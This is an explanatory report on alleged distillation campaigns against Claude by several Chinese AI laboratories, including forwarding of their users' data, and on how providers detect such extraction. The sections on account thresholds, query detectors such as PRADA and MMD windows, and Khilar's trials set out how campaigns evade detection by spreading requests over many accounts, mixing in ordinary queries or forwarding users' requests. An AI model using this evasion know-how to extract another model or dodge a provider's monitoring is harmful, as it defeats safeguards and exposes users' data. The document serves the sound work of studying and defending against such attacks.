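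The requests that DeepSeek relayed included internal documents from a Chinese technology company, with the full specifications and strategic aims of its main AI programme. Other requests came from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force, including a tool that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records. An IT worker handling data for a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry exposed working credentials for a government database.

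Xiaomi's replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had reached MiMo through routing services that are popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic had no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

Moonshot and Xiaomi both sent their traffic to Anthropic through proxy networks, whose operators may also have been able to read it. A password that an engineer typed into Kimi could therefore have reached Moonshot, the network's operator and Anthropic.

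It is less clear what the users had been told. In its general account of distillation, Anthropic says that laboratories rerouted requests without their users' knowledge or permission, but it says it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. It states that DeepSeek did not inform its customers, then says only that they were probably unaware. Anthropic thinks the practice probably breaches privacy laws and the laboratories' own terms of service.

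Chinese authorities appear to have taken the privacy allegations seriously. On 22 September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the country's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) reported that the regulator summoned all seven companies Anthropic had named but soon concentrated on those two. It did not focus on Alibaba, which ran by far the largest campaign. This suggests that the regulator cared more about Chinese users' data leaving the country than about the copying of Claude.

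An investigation does not confirm the allegations, and the regulator had not yet decided on any penalty. 林 notes that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours. 财新网's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation as baseless in fact and law. The ministry's response concerns the charge of copying and does not address whether the companies forwarded their customers' data.

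### How many requests each account sends

Anthropic's September figures let readers compare how heavily four operations used their accounts. If *A* accounts send *N* requests over *D* days, each account averages *N* / (*A* × *D*) requests a day. The comparison includes Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, which rotated its requests through 273 accounts.

| Operation | Requests | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
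|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 | About 857 |
| Zhipu, one data-processing operation | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 282 |
| Xiaomi, replayed sessions | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

The highest average is roughly 150 times the lowest. Alibaba's accounts were busy enough to stand out among people who chat with Claude, but not necessarily among programmers. An AI agent that writes software sends a request after almost every step, so one developer can generate hundreds in a day. An account in Moonshot's network, at six requests a day, looked like it belonged to someone who occasionally asks for help with an email.

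These averages assume that every account sent the same number of requests every day, which is unlikely. If Zhipu used each account for only one day, it sent about 2,800 requests from that account that day and none on the other nine. If a tenth of Moonshot's accounts forwarded all the requests, each of them sent about 56 a day and the rest sent none.

The averages also depend on which requests are counted. Zhipu's 770,609 exchanges were part of more than 3 million that Anthropic attributed to the company over the same ten days. If the same 273 accounts were used for all of them, the average rises from 282 to about 1,100 exchanges per account per day. Moonshot's total of more than 23 million exchanges between May and July averages about 250,000 a day, eight times the forwarding rate. Anthropic does not say how many accounts were used for the rest. If an account also served unrelated customers,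 its real traffic was higher than any of these figures.

No single threshold for daily requests per account would separate these operations from ordinary use. Suppose each operation divided its work evenly among its accounts. A threshold of 500 requests a day would flag Alibaba's accounts on the peak day but miss the other three operations. A threshold of ten would also flag Zhipu's and Xiaomi's accounts, but it would still miss Moonshot's forwarding and would flag many people who use Claude for everyday work.

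Operators can also respond to a threshold by adding accounts. To send 3 million requests a day with no account exceeding 500, Alibaba would have needed at least 6,000 accounts, about 2,500 more than it used. At the average US price of $0.26 per phone verification, the extra verifications would cost $650. Alibaba could easily afford that, even if other registration costs were many times higher.

A very low threshold would be much more expensive to evade, because at six requests per account the same daily volume would take 500,000 accounts, 25 times as many as the network of 20,000 that Anthropic described in February. Limits on each account can therefore restrict how much an operator collects, but a provider has to compare requests across accounts to find a campaign as thinly spread as Moonshot's.

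## Detecting extraction from the queries themselves

Researchers first built extraction detectors for single accounts, then for pairs of accounts, and more recently for the mixed traffic of many accounts. These detectors use only the queries, not evidence such as network addresses or payment details. A detector's detection rate is the share of campaigns, or of campaign accounts, that set off an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent traffic that does. A provider can usually raise the detection rate by tolerating more false alarms, so neither rate means much alone.

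### Distances between one account's queries

PRADA (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) is an early detector that researchers still use for comparison. At the time, much of the work on extraction concerned image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as handwritten digits or road signs. An attacker with few real pictures would alter them in small steps and submit the results to find out where the classifier's answer changed. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues expected the distances between these artificial pictures to be unnaturally regular.

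PRADA follows each account separately. For each new picture, it finds the most similar stored picture that the classifier put in the same category and records the distance between the two, calculated from their pixels. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops the extreme ones and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how closely numbers follow the bell curve of a normal distribution:

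*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ *x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, *x̄* is their average, and *a*ᵢ are fixed constants based on where sorted values from a normal distribution tend to fall. *W* is near 1 when the distances are normally distributed, as they roughly are for ordinary pictures. It drops when many distances cluster at one value, which happens if pictures are altered by the same amount each time. PRADA raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold.

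On the digit classifier, PRADA caused no false alarms among simulated ordinary users at a threshold of 0.96. It caught two attacks within 130 queries and a third, slower one after 5,560. The road-sign classifier needed a threshold of 0.87 to avoid false alarms, and at that level PRADA never detected one of the four attacks. A threshold of 0.94 caught it but also produced many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached. The threshold therefore depended on how regular innocent users' queries were, a problem that recurs in every later detector.

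Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew PRADA's threshold would need at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one to stay above it. They acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could evade PRADA altogether, which is the Sybil attack Douceur described in 2002.

Later attacks used large collections of existing photographs, or pictures from a generative model, and *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to both. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on batches of 500 queries to a road-sign classifier. PRADA caught 97 per cent of the batches from the older kind of attack but at most 1 per cent of those that used existing photographs. SEAT, a 2021 detector that looks for pairs of very similar queries, caught between 55 and 89 per cent, depending on the attack.

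In its original form, neither detector works well on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied both to written queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. PRADA flagged 49.0 per cent of attackers and 51.6 per cent of ordinary users, and SEAT flagged 15.0 and 14.3 per cent, so an alarm from either was almost no evidence of extraction.

### Testing whether two accounts collude

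FDINet, the detector that Yao and colleagues designed, also compares accounts with each other. It uses the numbers that the classifier computes internally as it processes a picture, which only the provider can see. For each category, the provider picks 20 or 100 typical pictures from its training data. It then measures how far each incoming picture is from these "anchors" at five stages of processing. The resulting list of distances describes how a query differs from the training data. Queries from the same attack tend to have similar lists.

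To test two accounts for collusion, FDINet compares the averages of their distances with a *t*-test:

*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / (*s* √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *x̄*₁ and *x̄*₂ are the two averages, *s* is the typical spread of the distances, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of queries. A large *t*, positive or negative, means that chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and FDINet treats the accounts as separate. If chance could explain it (a *p*-value above 0.05), FDINet treats them as colluding.

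FDINet treats the test's failure to find a difference as evidence of collusion, although such a failure does not prove that there is no difference. Its result therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the accounts' behaviour. Suppose two accounts have averages of 10.0 and 10.1, each with a standard deviation of 2. With 100 queries from each account, the absolute value of *t* is about 0.35, and FDINet classifies the accounts as colluding. With 50,000 queries from each, the same gap gives a value of about 7.9, and FDINet classifies them as unrelated.

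Yao and colleagues simulated 100 clients who sent 50,000 queries each, with between 2 and 20 of them colluding. They removed clients whose queries looked benign, then tested pairs of the remaining clients for collusion. They report an accuracy above 91 per cent for every attack. Read literally, their accuracy formula covers only pairs within the colluding group, so it would measure how often the test detects collusion but not how often it links unrelated clients. The test did wrongly link two different attacks that used the same collection of photographs. For a provider, this kind of error would group two independent laboratories together because they had downloaded the same public dataset.

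The amount of data is another obstacle. At about six requests a day, an account in Moonshot's forwarding operation would need nearly 23 years to send 50,000 requests. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so the provider would have to narrow down the pairs before testing any. Yao and colleagues expect their approach to transfer to language models but tested it only on images.

### Comparing a window of traffic with past traffic

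A provider can pool queries from many accounts and check whether the whole batch looks unusual, which avoids testing pairs. Liu and colleagues pool 1,500 queries at a time and call each batch a traffic window. A small language model converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector then compares the window's embeddings with those of past queries that the provider believes are innocent.

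The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For *m* past queries *x* and *n* new queries *y*, its squared value is estimated as

MMD² = [1 / *m*(*m*−1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + [1 / *n*(*n*−1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − [2 / *mn*] Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

where *k* is a similarity score, close to 1 for nearly identical queries and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The first term is the average similarity among past queries, the second is the average among new ones, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same mixture of topics, the terms roughly cancel.

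For example, let *k* be 1 when two queries share a topic and 0 otherwise. The history has 100 queries, 20 on each of five topics. An ordinary window of 100 queries with the same mix gives 0.192 + 0.192 − 0.400 = −0.016, which is zero apart from a small sampling effect. If a campaign replaces half of the window with maths questions, it then has 60 queries on maths and 10 on each of the other four topics, and the result is 0.192 + 0.394 − 0.400 = 0.186.

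A smaller campaign is much harder to detect. If it supplies 5 queries in the window instead of 50, the result is −0.014, barely different from that of the ordinary window. On average, a campaign that supplies a fraction *ρ* of the traffic contributes *ρ*² times the signal it would produce alone, so one that supplies 5 per cent of the traffic contributes one four-hundredth of that signal.

To set the alarm threshold, the provider compares many pairs of innocent batches with each other and takes the value that 95 per cent of them stay below. It needs no examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 combinations of extraction queries and ordinary ones, with these average results:

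| Share of the window that is extraction | Windows that set off an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Detection depends heavily on window size. On five of the combinations, the detection rate at a 5 per cent share fell from 74.4 per cent with 1,500 queries per window to 1.2 per cent with 100.

The method also assumes that the history contains no extraction queries. When Liu and colleagues made such queries 1 per cent of the history, detection of the most diluted campaigns fell by roughly half. At 5 per cent, the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of innocent windows, because clean traffic no longer resembled the history. A provider that has missed a long-running campaign may have a history contaminated in this way.

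The low false-alarm rate is probably due in part to the choice of ordinary traffic. In many of the combinations, that traffic came from a single dataset, such as film reviews or news articles, whereas a provider's customers ask about many subjects, and what they ask changes from week to week.

### A trial on real conversations

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (October 2026), Khilar tested Liu and colleagues' detector and several others on WildChat, a public log of real ChatGPT conversations. Liu and colleagues' detector raised false alarms in 11.6 per cent of weeks without extraction, although Khilar had set its target rate at 1 per cent.

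WildChat does not identify users, so the study treated each scrambled network address as an account. Khilar developed the detectors on about a million messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks. After fixing every design choice, Khilar ran the detectors once on data from 17 later weeks, which guards against detectors that work only because they were tuned to the test data. Khilar also recorded predictions before each experiment and published all 184, including the 74 that failed.

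Khilar inserted artificial campaigns of 50 accounts into these weeks. Together the accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each, so none was busier than a typical user. In the plain version, every query came from a published set of maths questions made for training models, while in the mixed version half were ordinary messages from WildChat. Detectors that judged each account separately caught almost none of the plain campaigns.

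The most robust detector, which Khilar calls hollowed selection, looks for accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same direction. It first summarises each account's queries as a vector, *y*, that describes how its mix of topics differs from the previous four weeks' traffic, after removing any drift common to all accounts. It then compares every two accounts *a* and *b* by

*R*ₐᵦ = (*y*ₐ · *y*ᵦ) / (‖*y*ₐ‖ ‖*y*ᵦ‖)

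The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two accounts' vectors, so it ignores their length. Suppose the first number in each vector measures extra interest in maths and the second extra interest in chemistry. An account at (4, 0) and one at (2, 0) score 1, although the second asks half as many extra maths questions. A chemistry student at (0, 9) is more unusual than either but scores 0 with both. Mixing in ordinary messages shortens a campaign account's vector without turning it much, so the campaign's accounts still match. The detector finds the group of accounts that match most closely and checks whether its queries are more concentrated on a topic than those of the most distinctive groups in past weeks.

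A second detector, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 such groups and keeps the highest score. It can find a campaign even when another group in the data is more coordinated. But scoring more groups also gives innocent ones more chances to produce a high score, so the detector needs a stricter threshold.

Khilar tested smaller campaign shares by pooling accounts from different weeks into larger populations. The thresholds for these populations came from the innocent test data itself, so the results show how a perfectly calibrated detector might perform, whereas a provider has to set its threshold in advance.

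| Accounts watched | Campaign's share of accounts | Threshold | Hollowed selection: plain / mixed campaign | Multi-outlier selection: plain / mixed campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 252, same week | About 20% or more | Set in advance | 100% / 50–57% | 97% / 0% |
| 260–469, same week | About 11–19% | Set in advance | 100% / 96% | 100% / 0% |
| 1,000, pooled | 5% | Ideal | 100% / 7% | 100% / 100% |
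| 10,000, pooled | 0.5% | Ideal | 3% / 3% | 100% / 17% |

At realistic thresholds, both detectors raised false alarms in about 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of cases in the 17 later weeks. Results for large populations were worse than the table suggests. In populations of 5,000 to 7,552, the best practical calibration of multi-outlier selection still had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and caught at most a tenth of the mixed campaigns. Khilar found no detector that a provider could use when a campaign's accounts made up 2.5 per cent or less of the population. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05 per cent, a tenth of the smallest share in the study.

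Some false alarms came from legitimate use rather than chance. When Khilar simulated a customer running a standard maths test, hollowed selection flagged the customer every time with ten accounts and 34 per cent of the time with three. The detector responds to many accounts sharing an unusual topic, so a company evaluating Claude before buying it can look just like a laboratory copying it.

Khilar argues that innocent coordination sets the limit on what any such detector can find. Students with the same homework and employees using the same script also form groups. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks without a campaign, an innocent group appears whose queries follow exactly the same statistical pattern as a campaign's. A detector with a false-alarm rate of α can then catch that campaign at most α/π of the time. If such groups appear in one such week in ten and the provider accepts false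 alarms in 1 per cent of those weeks, it can catch at most 10 per cent of these campaigns.

This applies most directly to forwarded requests, whose pattern may match innocent traffic almost perfectly because ordinary users wrote them. Khilar did not simulate forwarding. Forwarding might leave some trace, for example if one account contains several people's unrelated conversations or the laboratory forwards only certain kinds of question.

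Innocent coordination also changes over time. One measure of it was 1.14 times the level expected by chance in the development weeks and 2.22 times in the later ones. A provider would have to keep measuring it, and the history used to do so may contain earlier campaigns. When a campaign had grown gradually during the weeks used to set the threshold, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98 to 32 per cent, and multi-outlier selection's fell from 89 per cent to zero.

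A provider can also accumulate evidence over several weeks. If each week's evidence is independent and a campaign shifts it by an average of *D* (in relative entropy, which measures how much two distributions differ), the best possible test takes about ln(1/α)/*D* weeks to detect the campaign, where α is the false-alarm rate. With α at 1 per cent and *D* at 0.5, that is about nine weeks. Disguising the queries to reduce *D* delays detection but does not prevent it unless *D* reaches zero. Nine weeks may be too late, since a laboratory can finish collecting its data in that time.

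Khilar simulated an active approach, in which the provider slows a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. It caught every simulated campaign that shifted work this way. But it also flagged a legitimate team with a shared work queue in 82 to 98 per cent of runs, and the trial took twelve weeks.

### What a campaign loses by avoiding detection

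An operator that disguises its queries may collect less useful answers. Khilar measured this by training a very small language model, with 360 million parameters, on the data each kind of campaign would collect. Before this training, the model solved 3.5 per cent of the problems in a school maths test. Training on 3,000 questions and answers from the plain campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. Data from the mixed campaign raised it by 7.6 points, and data from the best of the campaigns that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42 per cent of the plain campaign's gain.

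These figures are based on 400 test problems and two training runs, so the gains from the hidden campaigns amount to 4 to 18 extra problems solved. The answers also came from existing datasets and logs, not from a stronger model answering live.

The loss appeared only when the student had to learn something new. A different small model, which could already do much of the maths, gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and no more from 900. Mixing in ordinary messages did not measurably reduce its performance. A laboratory may therefore be able to adjust a capable model's style with too few queries for any of these detectors to pick up, but it needs many queries to teach a new skill.

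Khilar also calculated how much an operator could collect if the provider already knew which accounts belonged to the campaign, which is usually the hardest thing to find out. If a fraction *p* of ordinary queries concern the skill the operator wants, then over *n* queries the operator can add only about √(2*p*(1−*p*) *n* ln(1/α)) useful ones before the excess becomes detectable. In WildChat, about 1.48 per cent of queries were suitable maths questions. At 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, the operator would send 19,680 queries. About 291 of these would be on maths anyway, and the operator could add only about 51 more.

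Liu and colleagues found a similar loss in a smaller trial on film reviews. When they chose extraction queries to resemble ordinary traffic, detection at a 5 per cent share fell from 84 to 70 per cent, and the copied model's accuracy fell from 76 to 67 per cent. Neither estimate covers a laboratory that forwards its users' questions, because it already has plenty of queries that are both useful and natural.

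### A theoretical limit

Cryptographic theory also rules out a general guarantee that watching queries will stop extraction. If a well-known mathematical problem is hard, no efficient defence that judges clients by the distribution of their queries can both let honest clients use the model freely and stop dishonest ones before they can reconstruct it. This theorem applies to models that can be represented by a reasonably small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer).

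The problem, called learning parity with noise, is to recover a secret string of zeros and ones. The solver sees many randomly chosen sets of positions in the string and, for each set, whether the digits there add up to an odd or even number. Ordinary algebra recovers the string quickly if all the answers are correct, but if some fixed fraction of them are wrong and the solver doesn't know which, every known method becomes extremely slow as the string grows. The theorem assumes a strong version of this difficulty, in which no algorithm that runs somewhat faster than exponential time succeeds.

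Under that assumption, an attacker can choose queries that no efficient observer can distinguish from an honest client's, then use the secret that generated them to work out the model from the replies. The attacker can also choose all the queries in advance, so a defence cannot detect the attack by looking for queries that depend on earlier replies.

The theorem covers decision trees with queries drawn from particular mathematical distributions. It does not provide a way to copy Claude, whose users write in natural language and whose behaviour no small tree could represent. A detector may still catch most real campaigns. But for a class of models that includes such trees, nobody can prove that observing queries is enough to protect every model in the class. The theorem does not apply to evidence from outside the queries, such as payment records.

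### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Even a detector much better than those in the trials can produce mostly false flags, because campaign accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 5,000 of them take part in extraction campaigns. Its detector flags 99 per cent of campaign accounts and only 1 per cent of innocent ones:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In a campaign | 5,000 | 4,950 |
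| Innocent | 995,000 | 9,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,900 |

Only a third of the flagged accounts belong to campaigns. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would shut out almost 10,000 innocent customers. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.055 per cent, or one innocent account in 1,800, for nine flags in ten to be correct.

It is difficult to show that a detector is that accurate. If it raises no false alarms in *n* independent trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence). Part of Khilar's study had 24 weeks without a false alarm, so the true rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent. To support a rate of 0.055 per cent, a provider would need about 5,400 independent innocent cases without a false alarm. It has plenty of accounts to test, but it does not know for certain which are innocent, and accounts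 that share a template or an employer are not independent.

Results from small populations can mislead for the same reason. When campaigns made up at least a fifth of the accounts in Khilar's later trial, 94 per cent of the accounts that multi-outlier selection flagged belonged to campaigns. In pooled populations where campaigns made up around 1 per cent of accounts, that figure fell to 73 per cent in one case and 54 per cent in another.

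A second kind of evidence can remove most of the false flags. Suppose the provider then checks the 14,900 flagged accounts for shared payment cards or closely matched timing, and this check flags 90 per cent of the campaign accounts and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. That would leave 4,455 campaign accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so 98 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. This holds only if the errors in the two checks are unrelated. A company that tests a model from ten accounts may well send similar questions and pay with one card, so both checks could wrongly flag it.

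Query analysis can also extend a cluster that the provider has partly identified by other means. Khilar gave the detector 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts and had it add the accounts whose queries aligned most closely with theirs, which recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the campaign. The trial assumed ideal thresholds and a campaign of known size, so a provider would probably do worse.

### What providers disclose about their own detectors

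Providers can train detectors on confirmed campaigns, which outside researchers cannot see. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had built several classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to find extraction, and tools to detect coordination across many accounts. To identify a campaign, it considers volume, repetition, and how closely the content matches what is most valuable for training a model.

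One of Anthropic's classifiers looks for attempts to make Claude write out reasoning for use as training data. DeepSeek's prompts, for instance, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. Such requests are a more specific clue than an unusual topic, since few users have a reason to make them thousands of times.

Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any of these systems, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the roughly 24,000 accounts it reported were innocent, or how many campaign accounts it missed. Anthropic also says it detected MiniMax's campaign before the campaign ended and before MiniMax released the model it was training. It does not say whether the first clue came from the queries or from other evidence.

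## Linking accounts to one operator

Besides the queries, a provider has each account's payment record, sign-up details and a log of when and from where the account sent requests. Accounts under one operator tend to resemble each other in these respects. In DeepSeek's traffic, for example, Anthropic found shared payment methods and coordinated timing. But every such resemblance also occurs among unrelated accounts, so the provider has to judge how strongly each one indicates a common operator.

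### What accounts have in common

A shared payment card is one of the stronger links between accounts, because strangers rarely pay with the same one. But a research group, a family or several subsidiaries with a common accounts department may also share a card. A stolen card connects accounts to the thief, not to the person named on it. Different cards are little proof of separate operators, since one operator can give each account its own virtual card.

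Accounts with the same network address may run on the same server, but this clue is weaker when many people share the address or when the operator uses residential proxies. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, counted how many people logged in to Facebook from each address in one day. Most addresses had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000. A university or a mobile phone company can put thousands of people behind one address. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that providers also analyse network data about services that combine many accounts behind one interface, which would help them recognise a proxy network's servers.

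An operator who opens accounts in bulk usually fills in the forms with a program, which tends to leave a pattern. An account named anna.keller4471 looks normal by itself, but not among 300 new accounts whose names all combine a first name, a surname and four digits. Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015) used this idea to build a fake-account detector that judges a whole group of sign-ups at once, using statistics on the names, email addresses and employers entered. A university's IT department can produce the same kind of pattern when it registers a class, because it builds every student's email address from one formula.

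Requests also normally include the name and version of the program that sent them. This is good evidence of a shared operator when the program is rare and home-made, but not when it is a popular coding tool, because many developers use the same release. Even software made for running account pools is weak evidence, since much of it is public and unrelated operators may use the same program.

Accounts that start, pause and stop together may be controlled by one program, but they may also belong to people in one time zone, students with the same deadline, or companies that run scheduled jobs at midnight. An outage also synchronises unrelated accounts, because all customers return when the service does. Shared prompt templates can have innocent causes too. If a popular app asks its users to supply their own API keys, its instructions will appear in thousands of unrelated accounts.

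The provider can also watch where traffic goes after a ban. Suppose it bans an account that sent 600 chemistry questions a day, and three little-used accounts take up the same work within the hour. One operator probably controls all four. This is better evidence than a resemblance found in old records, because the provider chose when to impose the ban, and a coincidence at that moment is less likely. But an honest company whose key was banned by mistake would also move its work to its remaining keys, and an app with a backup account might do so automatically.

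Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change the provider's mind:

odds after = odds before × *P*(signal | same operator) / *P*(signal | different operators)

Suppose one operator controls 5,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts and the provider has identified one of them. The odds that another account, picked at random, belongs to the same operator are about 1 to 199. If 80 per cent of the operator's account pairs use the same coding tool, and 20 per cent of unrelated pairs do, a shared tool multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability to only 2 per cent. If 10 per cent of the operator's account pairs share a payment card, and one in 100,000 unrelated pairs does, a shared card alone multiplies the odds by 10,000 and raises the probability to 98 per cent.

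As with combined checks on flagged accounts, the provider may multiply signals together only if they arise independently. Innocent students may share a network address, an email pattern and a homework deadline because they attend the same university.

### SynchroTrap

Facebook had to link accounts on a very large scale long before AI providers did. Cao and colleagues at Duke University and Facebook built SynchroTrap, which looked for accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time. The researchers reasoned that someone who sells fake followers has limited machines and a deadline, so the seller's accounts tend to act from the same places, or on the same targets, within a short period.

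SynchroTrap records each action as an account *U*, a time *T* and a "constraint" *C*. The constraint is something the operator cannot vary cheaply, such as the network address or the page that the account "liked". Actions by two accounts match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour:

*C*ᵢ = *C*ⱼ and |*T*ᵢ − *T*ⱼ| ≤ *T*ₛᵢₘ

The system then calculates what share of the two accounts' actions match, using a measure called Jaccard similarity. If the accounts have *a* and *b* actions and *m* of them match, the similarity is

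*J* = *m* / (*a* + *b* − *m*)

It is 0 if nothing matches and 1 if everything does. For example, three accounts log in from the same network address on the same day:

| Account | Logins |
|---|---|
| A | 09:00, 13:00, 18:00, 22:00 |
| B | 09:20, 13:10, 18:30, 23:30 |
| C | 10:10, 14:05, 16:00, 19:15 |

With a one-hour window, A and B have three matching logins. Their last logins are 90 minutes apart, so they do not match. The similarity is 3 / (4 + 4 − 3) = 0.6. B and C also have three matches (09:20 and 10:10, 13:10 and 14:05, 18:30 and 19:15), so their similarity is also 0.6. A and C never log in within an hour of each other, so their similarity is 0.

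Finally, SynchroTrap uses single-linkage clustering: it links every two accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treats all accounts connected directly or through others as one cluster. At a threshold of 0.5, A is linked to B and B to C, so all three accounts form a cluster. At 0.7, no accounts are linked, so there is no cluster.

SynchroTrap compared accounts every day, added up the matches over a week, and then formed clusters. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, too many to compare every pair, so the system compared only accounts that shared a constraint. Facebook's security staff discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts because almost every account in the larger ones turned out to be malicious.

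In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with more than 2 million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Staff checked random samples by hand and confirmed that more than 99 per cent of the sampled accounts were malicious. Facebook's other defences had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts SynchroTrap found. The total number of malicious accounts was unknown, so the study could not measure what share SynchroTrap caught. The high accuracy also depended on a minimum cluster size that excluded pools as small as 150 accounts.

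An AI provider cannot simply copy Facebook's method for linking fake accounts. Many of those accounts had a common target, such as a page that someone had paid them to like. Extraction accounts all use the same model, but so does every other customer. The provider can still look for shared details such as network addresses and payment cards, but an operator can vary these. An operator that divides work among its accounts may also avoid using them at the same moment, because it sends each request to only one account.

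### The trace of a shared dispatcher

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) shows how a provider can find the trace that accounts leave by taking turns, using only the time each request arrived and the time its answer finished.

An account pool often has a few "workers", copies of a program that send a request, wait for the whole answer and then send the next. Code called the dispatcher chooses the account for each request. In Khilar's example, eight workers share 40 accounts, and the dispatcher uses the accounts in order, returning to account 1 after account 40. At most eight accounts are busy at any moment. They are close together in the operator's list, and the busy group moves through the list in order, whatever the requests are about.

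Khilar's simplest test measures how steady the pool's total activity is:

*R* = Var(*N*) / Σ Var(*X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is the number of requests that account *i* has in progress, *N* is the total for all the accounts, and Var is the variance over time. If one worker alternates between two accounts and always has one request in progress, each account switches between busy and idle but the total stays at 1, so *R* is 0. If two accounts are always busy at the same times, *R* is 2. For unrelated accounts, the fluctuations neither cancel nor reinforce each other, and *R* is about 1.

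If *K* workers are each busy a fraction *p* of the time and choose among *M* accounts at random, *R* is (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/*M*), which does not depend on *K*. With 40 accounts and workers that are busy 80 per cent of the time, *R* is about 0.2, so the variance of the total is about a fifth of what it would be for 40 unrelated customers.

A dispatcher that works through a list also makes the activity of particular accounts correlated. If each account is busy a fraction *u* of the time, and two accounts are busy together a fraction *q* of the time, their correlation is (*q* − *u*²) / (*u*(1 − *u*)). For example, if each account is busy 20 per cent of the time, two neighbours on the list that are busy together 15 per cent of the time have a correlation of 0.69. Two accounts far apart on the list that are never busy together have a correlation of −0.25. The provider can recover the order of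 the list from the table of correlations, then predict which account the operator will use next after a ban. In live tests, the measured correlations differed from Khilar's theoretical prediction by 0.015 to 0.020 on average.

In some pools, each worker keeps its own place in the list. A request on account 8 then regularly follows the end of an answer on account 7, and Khilar counts these hand-offs. The timing also gives the number of workers. If a pool sends two requests a second, and each worker waits three seconds for an answer and another second before its next request, the pool must have eight workers.

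Any group of accounts can show some pattern by chance. To measure how much, Khilar shifts each account's timeline by a random amount, which preserves the account's own rhythm but breaks any connection with the others. The tests for list order and hand-offs raise an alarm if the real pattern is more than six standard deviations above the average from about 40 such shifts.

#### Results on simulated and real traffic

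Khilar first tested the method on a small language model with simulated customers, then on published logs from Chutes, a platform that runs AI models for the public. The Chutes data covered three separate hours, each with between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. Khilar used one hour for development, fixed the code, and ran it once on each of the other two. The logs contained no known campaign, so Khilar added 11 simulated pools to each hour. The results for the two later hours were:

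| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave random groups of real accounts unflagged | 96–100% of groups |
| Identify the type of dispatcher behind a simulated pool | 10 of 11 pools in each hour |
| Rank the rest of a pool, given 20% of its accounts | AUC of 0.94–1.00 within 20 minutes, for four types of pool |
| Find a simulated pool with no accounts known in advance | Failed in both hours |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen account from the pool ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

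The ranking is the most useful result, because alarms based on queries tend to find only part of a campaign. In Khilar's earlier study, one detector flagged groups that consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts but contained only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign. A provider can use timing to extend such a group, by looking for accounts that are busy when the known ones are idle, or that start a request just after a known account finishes one.

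Even when a ranking has a high AUC, many of the accounts near the top can be unrelated to the pool, because accounts outside the pool far outnumber those in it. In a live test with 703 accounts, the ranking for one pool of 40 had an AUC of 0.97, but only 72 per cent of the 40 highest-ranked accounts belonged to the pool. The share was 59 per cent for a second pool and 29 per cent for a third. For one type of pool, the ranking was no better than chance.

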